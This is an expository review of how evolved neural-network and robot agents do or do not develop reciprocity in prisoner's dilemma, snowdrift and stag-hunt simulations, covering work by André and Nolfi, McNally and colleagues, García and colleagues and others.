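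A unit at (−3, −6) also defects at least 95% of the time. Two copies of it cooperate in 4.5% of rounds, against 4.7% for two copies of the unit at (0, −3), so the two kinds are hard to tell apart by their behaviour. But (−3, −6) is 8.5 away from (3, 0), twice as far as (0, −3) is. Partners in a population of defectors rarely cooperate, so a unit's response to cooperation hardly affects its score, and selection does little to stop mutation from moving the weights from one setting to the other. Two populations that behave alike can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to evolve reciprocity.

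Distance is only part of the difficulty, because selection also acts at every point along the way. The shortest path from (0, −3) to (3, 0) raises w and b equally, which leaves q, the chance of cooperating after D, at 0.047 and raises only p, the chance of cooperating after C. Suppose the residents of a large population all sit at (0, −3), pairs form at random, games are long, and cooperating gives the partner k times what the cooperator gives up.

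A mutant partway along the path has some degree of reciprocity r. When it meets a resident, it cooperates in an extra fraction rq of the rounds and gets nothing back, since residents ignore their partners. When it meets another mutant, both cooperate in q/(1 − r) of the rounds. Setting the average payoffs of mutants and residents equal shows that mutants do better only when their share of the population is above

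(1 − r) / ((k − 1)r).

For k = 3 the path looks like this:

| Part of the path covered | (w, b) | p | r | Cooperation between two mutants | Share of mutants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −3) | 0.047 | 0 | 4.7% | – |
| A quarter | (0.75, −2.25) | 0.182 | 0.135 | 5.5% | No share is enough |
| Half | (1.5, −1.5) | 0.500 | 0.453 | 8.7% | 60% |
| Three quarters | (2.25, −0.75) | 0.818 | 0.770 | 21% | 15% |
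| All | (3, 0) | 0.953 | 0.905 | 50% | 5% |

For roughly the first 40% of the path, r is below 1/3 and mutants do worse than residents however many of them there are. Halfway along the path, mutants would have to make up 60% of the population before selection favoured them. Complete reciprocators need to make up only 5%, which could happen by chance in a population of 100. The mutants' losses are small here because residents cooperate so seldom that a mutant has little cooperation to return. Even a complete reciprocator cooperates in only about four extra rounds per hundred against a resident. But selection doesn't help the population along the early part of the path, and a larger network may have disadvantages that a single unit doesn't.

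### Changing only the mutation rule

*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) kept the game and the strategies fixed and varied the mutations. Each strategy had three bits, which set its opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection. A 0 meant cooperate and a 1 meant defect, so always-defect was 111 and tit-for-tat was 001. The eight possible strategies competed in a Moran process. At each step, one member of the population reproduced and its copy replaced a member picked at random. Members with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce.

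Under uniform mutation, any strategy could turn into any other with equal probability. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and always-defect overtook it only when selection was very strong. When mutations instead flipped a single bit, tit-for-tat led over a much narrower range, and always-defect overtook it at much weaker selection.

In this coding the opening move has its own bit, so tit-for-tat is two flips from always-defect. If the opening flips first, the player cooperates once and then always defects, so it is exploited in the first round. If the response to C flips first, the player defects once and then copies its partner. Among players who always defect, this second type also defects in every round and earns exactly what they earn, so it can spread only by chance. If it becomes common, flipping the opening produces tit-for-tat, which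 in a long game with the usual 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs averages about 2.5 a round against this type, compared with the 1 a round that two players of this type earn against each other. Under uniform mutation, tit-for-tat doesn't have to wait for this type to spread by chance.

It may seem that the mutation rule should stop mattering once mutations are very rare. García and Traulsen worked out why it doesn't. With two strategies A and B and rare mutations, the population nearly always consists entirely of one or the other. The ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B is

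(rate of B → A mutations × chance that a single A takes over) / (rate of A → B mutations × chance that a single B takes over).

This ratio stays the same if both mutation rates are made a thousand times smaller. But as long as selection isn't infinitely strong, making one rate sufficiently larger than the other can outweigh any disadvantage in the game.

The overall mutation rate can matter too. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) evolved strategies encoded as probabilities of cooperating after each kind of past play. Their populations moved towards either cooperation or defection. Changing the mutation rate could switch them from one to the other, and so could changing how quickly new players replaced old ones or how much the players remembered.

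### The same game with different encodings

*Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints* (Ashlock, Kim and Leahy, 2006) makes the widest comparison of encodings. Ashlock, Kim and Leahy evolved players for the prisoner's dilemma as feedforward neural networks, lookup tables, Markov chains, two kinds of encoded state machine, and several kinds of small program built from logical functions or lists of instructions. The level of cooperation ranged from 0% to over 90%, depending on the encoding. To compare players built so differently, they used fingerprints, which summarise a strategy's behaviour and are explained in the section on identifying strategies. They concluded that the choice of encoding dominates how evolved players behave.

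That range could have several causes. Some encodings can't express certain strategies, some make them rare at the start, and some make them hard to reach by mutation. Wendy Ashlock (2007), in *Why Some Representations Are More Cooperative Than Others For Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for the cause by comparing lookup tables, state machines and neural networks. She matched each player to the closest of 12 reference strategies and counted the players matched to each one. These counts already differed significantly between encodings in the random starting populations, before any selection. After evolution, populations with different encodings tended to occupy different regions of the strategy space.

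Even the smallest encodings can produce quite different starting populations. If the four entries of a memory-one table are set by coin tosses, each of the 16 deterministic rules has a 6.25% chance of appearing. If the two weights and the bias of a threshold unit are drawn from one normal distribution centred on zero, tit-for-tat and always-defect each have a 10.8% chance, grim has a 4.4% chance, and win-stay, lose-shift never appears. A starting population of 100 would therefore contain, on average, about 11 tit-for-tat players if it used units and about 6 if it used tables, although nobody intended to favour tit-for-tat. Drawing the bias from a wider distribution than the weights would make always-cooperate and always-defect more common among the units.

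*The importance of mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation* (van den Berg and Weissing, 2015) compares four implementations that allow the same strategies. The strategies come either from genes that specify the behaviour directly or from a simple neural network, with two scenarios for the effect of mutations in each case. The probability that a mutation produces a given strategy differs greatly between the four implementations.

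Van den Berg and Weissing also found that a different evolutionarily stable strategy predominated in each implementation of the repeated snowdrift game. (A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, selection keeps rare mutants out.) In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each implementation had its own pattern of change over time. The average level of cooperation depended strongly on the implementation in both games.

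This is better evidence about mutation than the wider range Ashlock and colleagues reported, because all the implementations had the same strategies available. The snowdrift result also makes sense in theory. When a game has several stable strategies, selection alone doesn't determine which one a population reaches, and the strategy that mutation produces first or most often has an advantage. Researchers who evolve networks in only one encoding therefore can't yet attribute the winning strategy to the game.

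### Robots that never evolved to return help

In these models, one or a few mutations can produce a complete reciprocator. But the biologist Jean-Baptiste André had argued that real reciprocity requires several abilities to evolve together. André and Nolfi (2016) tested this in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, using simulated robots that had to physically cooperate.

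Two cylindrical robots, each 7 cm across, foraged in a square arena one metre wide with two food sources. A robot scored a point whenever it moved over food, which then reappeared elsewhere. Sometimes a robot got stuck and turned from green to blue. Breaking free took about 2,000 time steps on average if it was alone, but was five times faster if its partner came within a centimetre and stayed there. The helper lost foraging time while it waited. In an evaluation of 20,000 steps, a robot would get stuck about five times without help and about eight times with prompt help.

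A feedforward network controlled each robot. It had 17 sensor inputs for nearby objects and colours, a constant input, nine hidden units and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The robot's genome encoded the network's 182 weights in eight bits each, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping in an offspring. Each population had 100 robots, and a robot's number of offspring depended on how much food it gathered over five evaluations.

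The first robots had no memory, so they couldn't reciprocate. In ten runs of 500 generations with random partners, they became good foragers and hardly ever helped. André and Nolfi measured how often the best robot in each run released a stuck partner, then repeated the test with the partner invisible, so that help could come only by accident. The rate was 0.006 with a visible partner and 0.042 with an invisible one, so the robots were avoiding stuck partners, probably because collisions are harmful. In ten more runs, each robot's partner was its own clone, and the best robots' rate rose to 0.151, against 0.039 with an invisible partner. These robots typically stopped foraging to release the partner. The network could therefore learn the physical skill of helping within 500 generations when selection favored it.

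André and Nolfi then added a "memory" neuron. Its value was the fraction of times the robot had been stuck that its partner had released it. The value started at 1, so the partner began with a good record. With this input, the network could reciprocate without recurrent connections, by helping when the value was high and foraging when it was low.

In ten runs of 2,000 generations with random partners, reciprocity never evolved. The rate of helping stayed very low and didn't differ significantly from the rate in robots without memory. The help a robot had received made no difference to how much it gave.

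### A reciprocator that can invade but doesn't arise

A null result like this could mean that the network couldn't express conditional helping, or that conditional helping gave no advantage. André and Nolfi checked both possibilities by deliberately breeding a reciprocator. They fixed each robot's memory neuron at 0 or 1 for a whole evaluation, rewarded the robot for helping at 1 and penalised it for helping at 0. Four runs of 1,500 generations, each with 200 robots, produced many conditional helpers. The one they chose, Reciprocator, was the most likely to take over a population of 99 selfish robots from a single copy. It helped only when its memory neuron was highly active, so the network could express the strategy.

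They also bred an efficient forager that almost never helped, Selfish, and one that always helped a partner in need, Helper. A thousand simulated interactions for each pairing gave these average payoffs to the robot named on the left:

| | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

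Selfish and Helper robots face a prisoner's dilemma. A robot gets more by being Selfish, whether its partner is Selfish (152 rather than 132) or a Helper (205 rather than 198), but two Helpers get 198 each while two Selfish robots get 152 each.

A Reciprocator paired with a Selfish robot gets 147, which is 5 less than the 152 a Selfish robot gets with another Selfish robot. Paired with another Reciprocator, it gets 173, which is 13 more than the 160 a Selfish robot gets with a Reciprocator. If a fraction f of the population are Reciprocators and the rest are Selfish, Reciprocators do better on average only when 13f is greater than 5(1 − f), which means f must be above 5/18, or about 28%. André and Nolfi give this invasion barrier as 0.27.

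Two Reciprocators get less than two Helpers, 173 against 198. A likely reason is that when a robot breaks free before its partner arrives, it records a failure to help. If this happens the first time it gets stuck, its memory neuron falls straight from 1 to 0.

André and Nolfi next simulated evolution among the three types using these payoffs, with every type one mutation from every other. A population of 100 alternated between mostly Selfish robots and mostly Reciprocators with some Helpers. A population of 10,000 settled into a stable mixture with Reciprocators in the majority. Helpers and Reciprocators can coexist because each earns more than the other when it is rare. Helpers do slightly better when Reciprocators are common (175 to 173), and Reciprocators do better when Helpers are common (203 to 198). Without mutation, the two types balance at about 29% Helpers, where each gets about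 182 and a Selfish intruder gets about 173.

In 15 more simulations, André and Nolfi let the full robot genomes evolve and added the Reciprocator genome at an average rate of one robot per generation. Reciprocity persisted in all 15 and produced fairly high levels of helping. The added robots made up only about 1% of the population each generation, so their descendants must have multiplied to produce that much helping. Because André and Nolfi never stopped adding Reciprocators, the experiment doesn't show how long reciprocity would have lasted without them while mutations kept damaging the genome. It does show that selection in this task doesn't simply remove reciprocators.

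### What lay between defection and reciprocity

The evolved populations contained a few robots that helped more when their memory neuron was active. They all had low fitness and were present only because mutation kept producing them. Some were so attracted to their partners that they would "forget to eat", as André and Nolfi put it. Others collided with their partners and couldn't separate, and others helped inefficiently. The Reciprocator had none of these problems, but it had spent 1,500 generations being directly rewarded for helping conditionally.

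To estimate how far such a robot was from the Selfish genome, André and Nolfi selected for efficient conditional helping and for similarity to that genome at the same time. They obtained 62 reciprocating genomes, which differed from Selfish at 25 positions in the network on average and at 15 in the closest case. They conclude that turning a defector into an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 independent mutations. However, 15 is the shortest distance their search found, and a closer reciprocator may exist.

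The difficulty was getting the right changes together, not getting enough of them. Each weight had eight digits, each with a 1% chance of flipping, so an average offspring differed from its parent at about 14 of the 182 weights. The chance that one offspring changes every weight in a particular set of 15 is about 2 in 10¹⁷, whether or not the new values are suitable. The ten runs with memory produced about two million offspring in total. Many different sets of changes might work, so this isn't the probability of reciprocity, but it explains why reciprocity is unlikely to arise in a single offspring.

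Evolution usually overcomes such odds by accumulating improvements one at a time. This worked for the clones because each small increase in helping raised the pair's payoff. Robots with random partners got no such benefit from small steps toward reciprocity. Reciprocating clumsily lowered a robot's payoff immediately, and even reciprocating skillfully would gain it nothing until about 28% of the others also reciprocated. Biologists call this a bootstrapping problem, because selection can maintain and refine reciprocity once it is common but does not help it become common in the first place.

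Since reciprocity does exist in some animals, André and Nolfi tried two ways around the problem. First, they started ten populations with the Helper genome, so that the robots already helped, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations with random partners. Helping declined quickly, before any robot made it conditional. This is probably because a Selfish robot among Helpers would score 205, while a Reciprocator would score 203 and the Helpers 198. Mutations that merely weaken helping are also presumably much more common than ones that make it depend on the memory neuron.

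The other attempt followed a suggestion by Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton. If only some partners are relatives, a partner's help might be evidence of kinship, and robots that helped only helpers would mostly be helping their kin. Ten random populations evolved for 1,000 generations in which each robot met a clone half the time and a random partner otherwise, and then for 1,000 generations with random partners only. Reciprocity again failed to evolve, because robots within a population became so similar in how much they helped that help no longer distinguished relatives from strangers.

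André proposed a third route to reciprocity in 2015, which the robot experiments did not test. In this route, a small amount of cooperation first evolves for selfish reasons, and this cooperation is more beneficial when the partner also cooperates. Adjusting its effort to its partner's then helps an individual immediately, even if no others do it. This creates a fitness gradient towards conditional behaviour, which was missing in the other two scenarios.

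### Coordination without a temptation to defect

Selfish robots gained by leaving their partners stuck, so it's unclear from this task how much of the trouble came from that temptation. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (Bernard, André and Bredeche, 2016) removed the temptation by using a stag hunt, where a hunter can catch a hare alone for a small, certain reward or join a partner to catch a stag for a much larger one. If the partner hunts stags, the best reply is to hunt stags too.

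Two simulated robots hunted in an arena with 18 prey. A hare was worth 50. A stag was worth 500 to each robot if both were present at the catch, and nothing to a robot that caught it alone. Each robot's network had eight hidden units and 410 inheritable weights. Populations of 20 evolved for 3,000 generations, after first evolving to hunt in an arena with only hares. Bernard and colleagues also ran a conventional version of the model, in which a single gene with two variants determined whether an individual hunted hares or stags.

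The robots switched to hunting stags together in all 30 runs with the single gene, but did so to any extent in only one of 30 runs with the networks. Even in that run, stags made up less than 30% of the catch. If both kinds of hunter catch prey equally fast, stag hunting is the better strategy once the chance of meeting another stag hunter is above 10%, which takes only three stag hunters in a population of 20. But each of the three also had to be able to coordinate. In every run that ended in cooperation, the robots circled each other as they approached a stag, so that each kept its partner in view.

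Further experiments separated the obstacles. Each of these also had 30 runs and, except where the table says otherwise, began with hare hunters.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 1 run clearly cooperative; in 2 more, half the prey were stags |
| A stag caught alone is worth 50 | 2 runs switched fully to stags; in 3 more, over half the prey were stags |
| Partners are clones | 4 runs cooperative; in 2 more, over 75% of the prey were stags |
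| Clones with random initial weights | In 12 runs, over half the prey were stags |
| 6 prey instead of 18 | In 9 runs, over 30% of the prey were stags |
| 30 prey instead of 18 | Cooperation never evolved |

Rewarding robots for stags they caught alone removed the risk of hunting stags, but in 25 of the 30 runs the robots hunted both kinds of prey alone. With fewer prey, two hunters were more likely to meet at the same stag by accident, so a mutant could benefit before it had learned to coordinate.

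Clones are the most useful comparison for André and Nolfi's robots, because a mutant whose partner is its clone never has to wait for others to cooperate. Relatedness therefore removes the frequency barrier in both tasks. This was enough for helping to evolve among the foragers, where a slightly higher chance of releasing a partner was already beneficial. It was much less effective among the hunters, where evolving only half of the coordination brought little benefit even to a pair of clones. The frequency barrier and the lack of useful intermediate steps are therefore separate problems, and a population that has not yet evolved reciprocity can face both.

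However, these hunters had no memory of their partners, and the stag hunt doesn't require reciprocity. So the experiment supports the general point about bootstrapping, but it isn't another example of reciprocity failing to evolve.

### How far the robots explain animals

André and Nolfi offer their result as a partial explanation for why reciprocity seems rare in nature. They don't claim that it can't evolve, and they cite evidence for it in vampire bats, impala and vervet monkeys, among other species. Their evidence is strongest against the common assumption in game theory that one mutation can turn a defector into an efficient reciprocator. A model built on that assumption can predict widespread reciprocity in a task where the full behaviour never evolves. The controls make this convincing for their robots, because the efficient reciprocator could invade when the experimenters supplied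 it.

This is much weaker evidence about animals. Even if reciprocity evolves in none of ten runs, its chance of evolving in any one run could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Natural populations may be far larger than 100 and last many more than 2,000 generations. Their members also often interact with neighbours or relatives, so rare reciprocators meet each other more often than they would under random pairing, which makes it easier for reciprocity to evolve.

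The distance of 15 positions is specific to one body, one network and one way of encoding weights, and nobody has measured the corresponding distance in an animal. An animal that already recognises individuals and learns which of them bring it food may need only a small change to start favouring those that helped it, whereas the robots had to develop conditional helping within the same small network that steered their wheels. Existing skills may not be enough, however, because the populations that started as Helpers could already find and release a partner and still evolved back to selfishness.

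It is also uncertain how rare reciprocity is. André and Nolfi acknowledge the argument that reciprocity is hard to demonstrate in the wild and that researchers shouldn't demand a literal match to the models, but they maintain that it is marginal outside humans. The two robot studies share an author and a general method, so they aren't fully independent. They make bootstrapping a plausible cause of reciprocity's rarity, but biologists would have to test this species by species.

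### Diagnosing a run without reciprocity

When a population of networks fails to evolve reciprocity, it makes sense to check whether the network can express it before examining selection. For a small network, the experimenter can settle this by setting the weights by hand or by proving that no weights work, as in the proof that a threshold unit cannot play win-stay, lose-shift. For a larger network, the experimenter can reward the correct response to each situation directly, as André and Nolfi did. Failure to find suitable weights this way is weaker evidence than a proof, since a blind search can do badly even when a solution exists (see the section on reading and repairing strategies).

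If the network can reciprocate, the experimenter next needs to check whether reciprocity is advantageous in the game as set up. This requires the payoffs for every pairing of the reciprocator with the strategies that evolved. The experimenter can conclude little from a single reciprocator losing among defectors, because André and Nolfi's lost too. A better test is to find the share of the population at which reciprocators begin to do better, then introduce more than that share, with mutation left on, and see whether they persist. If no share is enough, the game may be too short or the benefit of cooperation too small, and no change to the mutation rule will make selection favour that reciprocator.

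Looking for a mutational path from defection to reciprocity is worthwhile only if reciprocity is both possible and advantageous. The experimenter can breed reciprocators that stay as close as possible to an evolved defector, then measure how well the intermediate networks do while they are rare. Averaging the weights of a defector and an unrelated reciprocator is a poor way to construct intermediates, because the two networks' hidden units may be in different orders. A more direct test is to vary the size or structure of the mutations while keeping the game and the network the same. If reciprocity then evolves reliably, the original mutation rule was at least part of the reason it had not evolved before. If it still does not evolve, it takes 59 runs without reciprocity, compared with André and Nolfi's ten, to conclude with 95% confidence that its chance of evolving is below 5% per run.

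## Evolving networks against one another

When networks play each other, a population that evolves reciprocity may not keep it, because each network's opponents change as the population does. A strategy that scores well now can score badly a few hundred generations later. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) followed such populations for 50,000 generations per run. To test whether dealing with cooperative partners could favour larger brains, they also let the size of the networks evolve.

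### Networks that gain and lose nodes

Each network had two inputs, its own payoff and its partner's payoff from the previous round, and one output, the probability of cooperating. The hidden layer could hold up to ten "cognitive" nodes (ordinary sigmoid units) and up to ten "context" nodes. Each context node gave one cognitive node a recurrent connection, so a network could build up a memory of many rounds. The largest possible network had 40 weights. The first move was a separate inherited trait, because there were no payoffs before the first round. A network with no hidden nodes repeated that move in every round, so it always cooperated or always defected.

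In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were T = 7, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 1. This is a donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, with two points added to every payoff. The high ratio of benefit to cost favours reciprocity. In the snowdrift game, the payoffs were T = 8, R = 5, S = 2 and P = 1.

When the inputs are payoffs, a network of a given size can express fewer strategies in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each payoff is a weighted sum of the two moves, so a node that receives both payoffs can do exactly what a node that receives both moves can do. One cognitive node without a context node can therefore still play the same 14 of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules. In the snowdrift game, the player and partner get (5, 5) after CC, (2, 8) after CD and (8, 2) after DC. The first pair is exactly halfway between the other two, so a single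 node can't cooperate after CC and defect after both CD and DC. The node therefore can't play grim or win-stay, lose-shift, and is left with 12 rules.

Each population had 50 networks, and every network played every other. Fitness was the average payoff per round minus a penalty for the number of nodes. Networks reproduced asexually in proportion to fitness. Mutation changed the weights and thresholds of the offspring, and sometimes added or removed a node. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times, which came to 50 million networks.

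McNally and colleagues added no noise to the moves because the sigmoid output already supplies it. An unconditional network can push its output very close to 0 or 1 and almost never make a mistake. A conditional network has to move its output between those extremes, so it makes more mistakes. They considered this realistic, since animals should also err more in complicated decisions. Reciprocators in this model are therefore at a disadvantage both because they need more nodes and because they make more errors.

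### The strategies that evolved

Both games produced networks resembling tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect, and win-stay, lose-shift. McNally and colleagues classified each network by the strategy it most resembled (see the section on identifying strategies). They also examined some networks individually and found more variety than the four labels suggest.

Many of the networks that resembled tit-for-tat waited for two defections (tit-for-two-tats) or more before retaliating. Others retaliated twice for a single defection. Many networks that resembled win-stay, lose-shift switched to constant defection once the opponent's behavior was close enough to always-defect, which fixes the plain strategy's weakness against constant defectors. Some versions of grim needed more than one defection to set them off. "False cooperators" opened with cooperation and then defected, though many of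 them cooperated again after a long run of defections.

None of these strategies lasted, and cooperation rose and fell repeatedly within a run. When it rose, conditional strategies were common, and always-cooperate spread after them. Defectors or harsher conditional strategies could then invade.

Mastrianni and Farias (2015) repeated the study as a student project, using NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a network's connections along with its weights. In ten runs of 10,000 generations for each game, they also found that the snowdrift game led to more cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma.

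### How cooperation collapses and returns

The simplest version of the cycle involves deterministic strategies that make no mistakes. The table follows two examples from García and van Veelen, with the payoffs from their simulations (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a 3/4 chance of another round. The table's payoffs are per-round averages weighted toward earlier rounds, because a game may end before the later ones.

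| Residents | Newcomer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Both earn 3, so the newcomer can spread only by chance |
| Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate | Always-defect | The newcomer earns more than 3 if always-cooperate makes up over 56% |
| Always-defect | Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies | Both earn 1, so the newcomer can spread only by chance |
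| Always-defect and suspicious tit-for-tat | A player that cooperates twice and then copies | The newcomer earns more than 1 if suspicious tit-for-tat makes up over 26% |

The first two rows quantify how cooperation collapses among tit-for-tat players. Always-cooperate can spread by random drift because selection doesn't act against it. A defector earns 4 from an always-cooperate player but only 1.75 from a tit-for-tat player, so defectors can't spread until the share of always-cooperate players happens to pass 56%.

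The other two rows show how cooperation returns. As in García and Traulsen's model, suspicious tit-for-tat is the stepping stone out of always-defect. A player that opens with two cooperations loses the first round against it, but both cooperate from then on, and the player averages 2.25. Once suspicious tit-for-tat is common enough, this payoff outweighs the player's losses against the remaining defectors.

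García and van Veelen call such a sequence an indirect invasion. First a neutral mutant, which selection neither favours nor opposes, spreads by chance. A strategy that couldn't have invaded by itself can then do so. A neutral mutant that starts as one copy in a population of N has a probability of about 1/(Ns) of reaching a share s. Always-cooperate therefore has about a 3.6% chance of reaching 56% in a population of 50, and about a 0.18% chance in a population of 1,000. Any one mutant will probably fail to spread that far, but new ones keep appearing over a long run.

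In McNally's populations, selection as well as chance favoured replacing reciprocators with unconditional cooperators when nearly everyone cooperated. An unconditional cooperator needs no hidden nodes, so it avoids the complexity penalty that a reciprocator incurs, and it also makes fewer mistakes. Penalising complexity to keep networks small therefore probably speeds up the collapse as a side effect.

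### Why no strategy is safe for good

García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that no strategy can stop the cycle, whether by keeping unconditional cooperators from becoming common or in some other way. Their proof applies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of another round is high enough and mutation can produce any strategy. Every equilibrium then has some path out of it through neutral mutants.

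Two copies of a deterministic strategy always produce the same sequence of moves when they play each other. A mutant can follow that sequence and differ only in how it would respond to moves that never occur. It earns the same as the residents, so selection can't remove it. A third strategy can then profit from a deviation that the mutant fails to punish, or from an offer of cooperation that the mutant rewards. More memory or computing power doesn't prevent this, since a more complicated strategy also has responses that are never used when it plays a copy of itself.

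García and van Veelen measured how often indirect invasions occur by evolving finite-state machines with no fixed limit on the number of states. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations of more than 500, and for all of them in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, strategies more often spread by chance despite selection against them.

The theorem doesn't transfer exactly to small networks. A network with a fixed architecture can express only some strategies, and the others may be unable to displace one of them. Sigmoid networks also make mistakes, so every response is occasionally tested, and a mutant that responds differently is rarely exactly neutral. The evidence for cycles in networks like McNally's therefore comes from the simulations, though the theorem suggests why cycles are hard to avoid.

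The theorem also does not establish how much of the time a population will cooperate. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that large populations under fairly strong selection cooperate almost completely over a broad range of mutation rates, though very strong selection narrows that range. It concludes that more diversity favours cooperation in large populations, up to a limit.

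This could happen because frequent mutation keeps a few defectors in the population, and they exploit unconditional cooperators. With the payoffs in the table, tit-for-tat averages 0.75 against a defector and always-cooperate averages 0. If 4% of the population are defectors, tit-for-tat earns 0.03 more per round than always-cooperate. This advantage is small, but selection acts on it in every generation. It would disappear if the penalty for tit-for-tat's extra nodes were more than 0.03.

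### When selection favoured more nodes

To measure selection for size, McNally and colleagues calculated the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes in each generation. A positive covariance means that networks with more nodes tended to have more offspring, despite the fitness penalty for additional nodes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for more nodes was strongest while cooperation was rising from near zero, because a network then gains by distinguishing partners that will return cooperation from those that won't. When cooperation was falling near zero, it was mostly because always-defect was spreading, and that strategy needs no nodes. In the snowdrift game, selection for nodes peaked when cooperation was just above 23%, the level that McNally and colleagues give for players who meet only once (the payoffs alone imply 25%). Cooperation could fall back towards that level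 because harsher conditional strategies were spreading, so even a decline could favour more nodes.

The strategies that drove this selection changed as cooperation rose. When less than half of all moves in the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative, selection for nodes was slightly weaker where tit-for-tat-like networks were common (rank correlation ρ = −0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1) and slightly stronger where always-defect-like networks were common (ρ = 0.11). Many of these always-defect-like networks were stingy conditional strategies that were closer to always-defect than to the other three types. Once at least half of the moves were cooperative, selection for nodes increased with the share of tit-for-tat-like networks (ρ = 0.55) and of networks resembling win-stay, lose-shift (ρ = 0.32). McNally and colleagues describe this as an arms race, in which complicated strategies select for other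 complicated strategies that can outwit them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the frequency of cooperation tended to fall as the average number of nodes rose (ρ = −0.23), while in the snowdrift game it barely changed (ρ = 0.009). In both games, cooperation varied more among populations with larger networks and reached higher maximum levels.

The timing of the cycle could produce the negative correlation by itself, even if adding nodes doesn't make a network less cooperative. Selection favours nodes when cooperation is rare and starting to rise, and unconditional cooperators without nodes spread once cooperation is common. A direct test would fix the maximum number of nodes at, say, two, five and ten in separate sets of runs and compare the average levels of cooperation.

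The correlation of 0.009 has a p-value below 0.0001, but it explains less than 0.01% of the variation in rank. The p-value can be that small because the ten runs contain 500,000 generations. It should be treated with caution, since successive generations consist of parents and their offspring and are far from independent. Calculating ρ separately for each run would be more informative. If there were no real relationship, all ten values would have the same sign only about once in 512 tries.

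### Is the number of nodes a measure of intelligence?

McNally and colleagues measured a network's intelligence by its number of nodes, much as biologists compare species by brain size or number of neurons. They stated explicitly that this measures a network's potential for complex behaviour, not how wise that behaviour is.

The number of nodes is a rough measure even of a network's potential. A network with ten nodes whose weights are all near zero plays like a network with none. One cognitive node is enough for tit-for-tat, but two nodes that do the same job still count as two. A context node and a second cognitive node each add one to the count, although the first adds memory and the other adds a new way to combine inputs. The penalty should eventually remove useless nodes, but mutation keeps adding new ones.

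The covariance with fitness has a similar weakness. Because the networks reproduce asexually, offspring inherit all of their parent's weights and nodes together. If a network succeeds because of one good weight, its number of nodes spreads too, whether or not the extra nodes contributed anything. An experimenter can check for this by deleting each node in turn and measuring the change in play and payoff. The experimenter can also give every network an inherited number that has no effect, then measure how much it covaries with fitness through ancestry alone.

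The study does show that playing these games can favour larger networks even when each added node carries a fitness penalty, although the experimenters did not reward size directly. McNally and colleagues take this as support for the social intelligence hypothesis, the idea that social life drove the evolution of advanced cognition. The result shows that the proposed cause could work, but establishing that it did in primates or birds would require evidence from animals, whose brains also help them find food, use tools and learn from each other.

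### Cooperation that depends on who the opponent is

Morozov and Feigel (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, propose a different way for cooperation to evolve. In their model, a player's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent, for example with the opponent's appearance and patterns of behaviour. They report high levels of cooperation without assuming that players are related, live in a structured population, or have any explicit arrangement to reciprocate. However, players must meet more than once and recognise each other consistently.

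Morozov said in an interview for Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All* that the one change from earlier models was to make cheating and cooperating "relational", so that a player can be nice to some opponents and less nice to others. A neural network can do this if some of its inputs describe the opponent. Its weights then determine how generous it is to each kind of opponent, and a mutation can change its generosity to one kind more than another.

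AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press release about the study, reports that populations repeatedly became highly cooperative across thousands of simulations, and that cooperation survived the arrival of new defectors. The caption to its illustration describes two populations over 2,000 generations, one of which became almost fully cooperative and stayed that way while the other collapsed into selfishness. Because the same kind of model can produce either outcome, the proportion of runs that end in cooperation matters, but the press release doesn't give it. Two thousand generations is also short compared with McNally's 50,000, and a population that looks settled over that period could still collapse later.

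Rutgers, Morozov's university, presented the result as turning the prisoner's dilemma upside down, and quoted him as saying that for 75 years the dilemma has implied that "cheaters always take over in the long run". That is true of simple models in which players meet at random and treat everyone alike, but not of the repeated game, where tit-for-tat can resist defectors if another round is likely enough. Cooperation also recovered in Axelrod's evolving populations in 1987. Findings about repeated encounters don't change the single-round game, in which defecting earns more whatever the opponent does.

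The narrower claim, that cooperation needs no explicit reciprocity, is more interesting. In the donation game, a player's payoff is the benefit times the help it receives, minus the cost times the help it gives. Selection therefore increases inherited helpfulness only if players who give more also receive enough extra help to outweigh the cost. If players who give one extra unit of help receive β extra units, β must be greater than the cost divided by the benefit. This condition holds in any model of the game, so opponent-specific responses can help cooperation spread through selection only if they produce this association between giving and receiving.

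Reciprocity produces it directly, since β is then the partner's degree of reciprocity, r, in a long game. Responses to appearance can also produce it, but less securely. Suppose everyone in a population looks alike and cooperates with anyone who looks the same. With McNally's benefit of 5 and cost of 1, each player gains 4 per round. A mutant that looks the same but never cooperates gains 5, so it spreads. Cooperation is protected only if appearance and cooperation stay linked, for instance because the same inherited numbers affect both.

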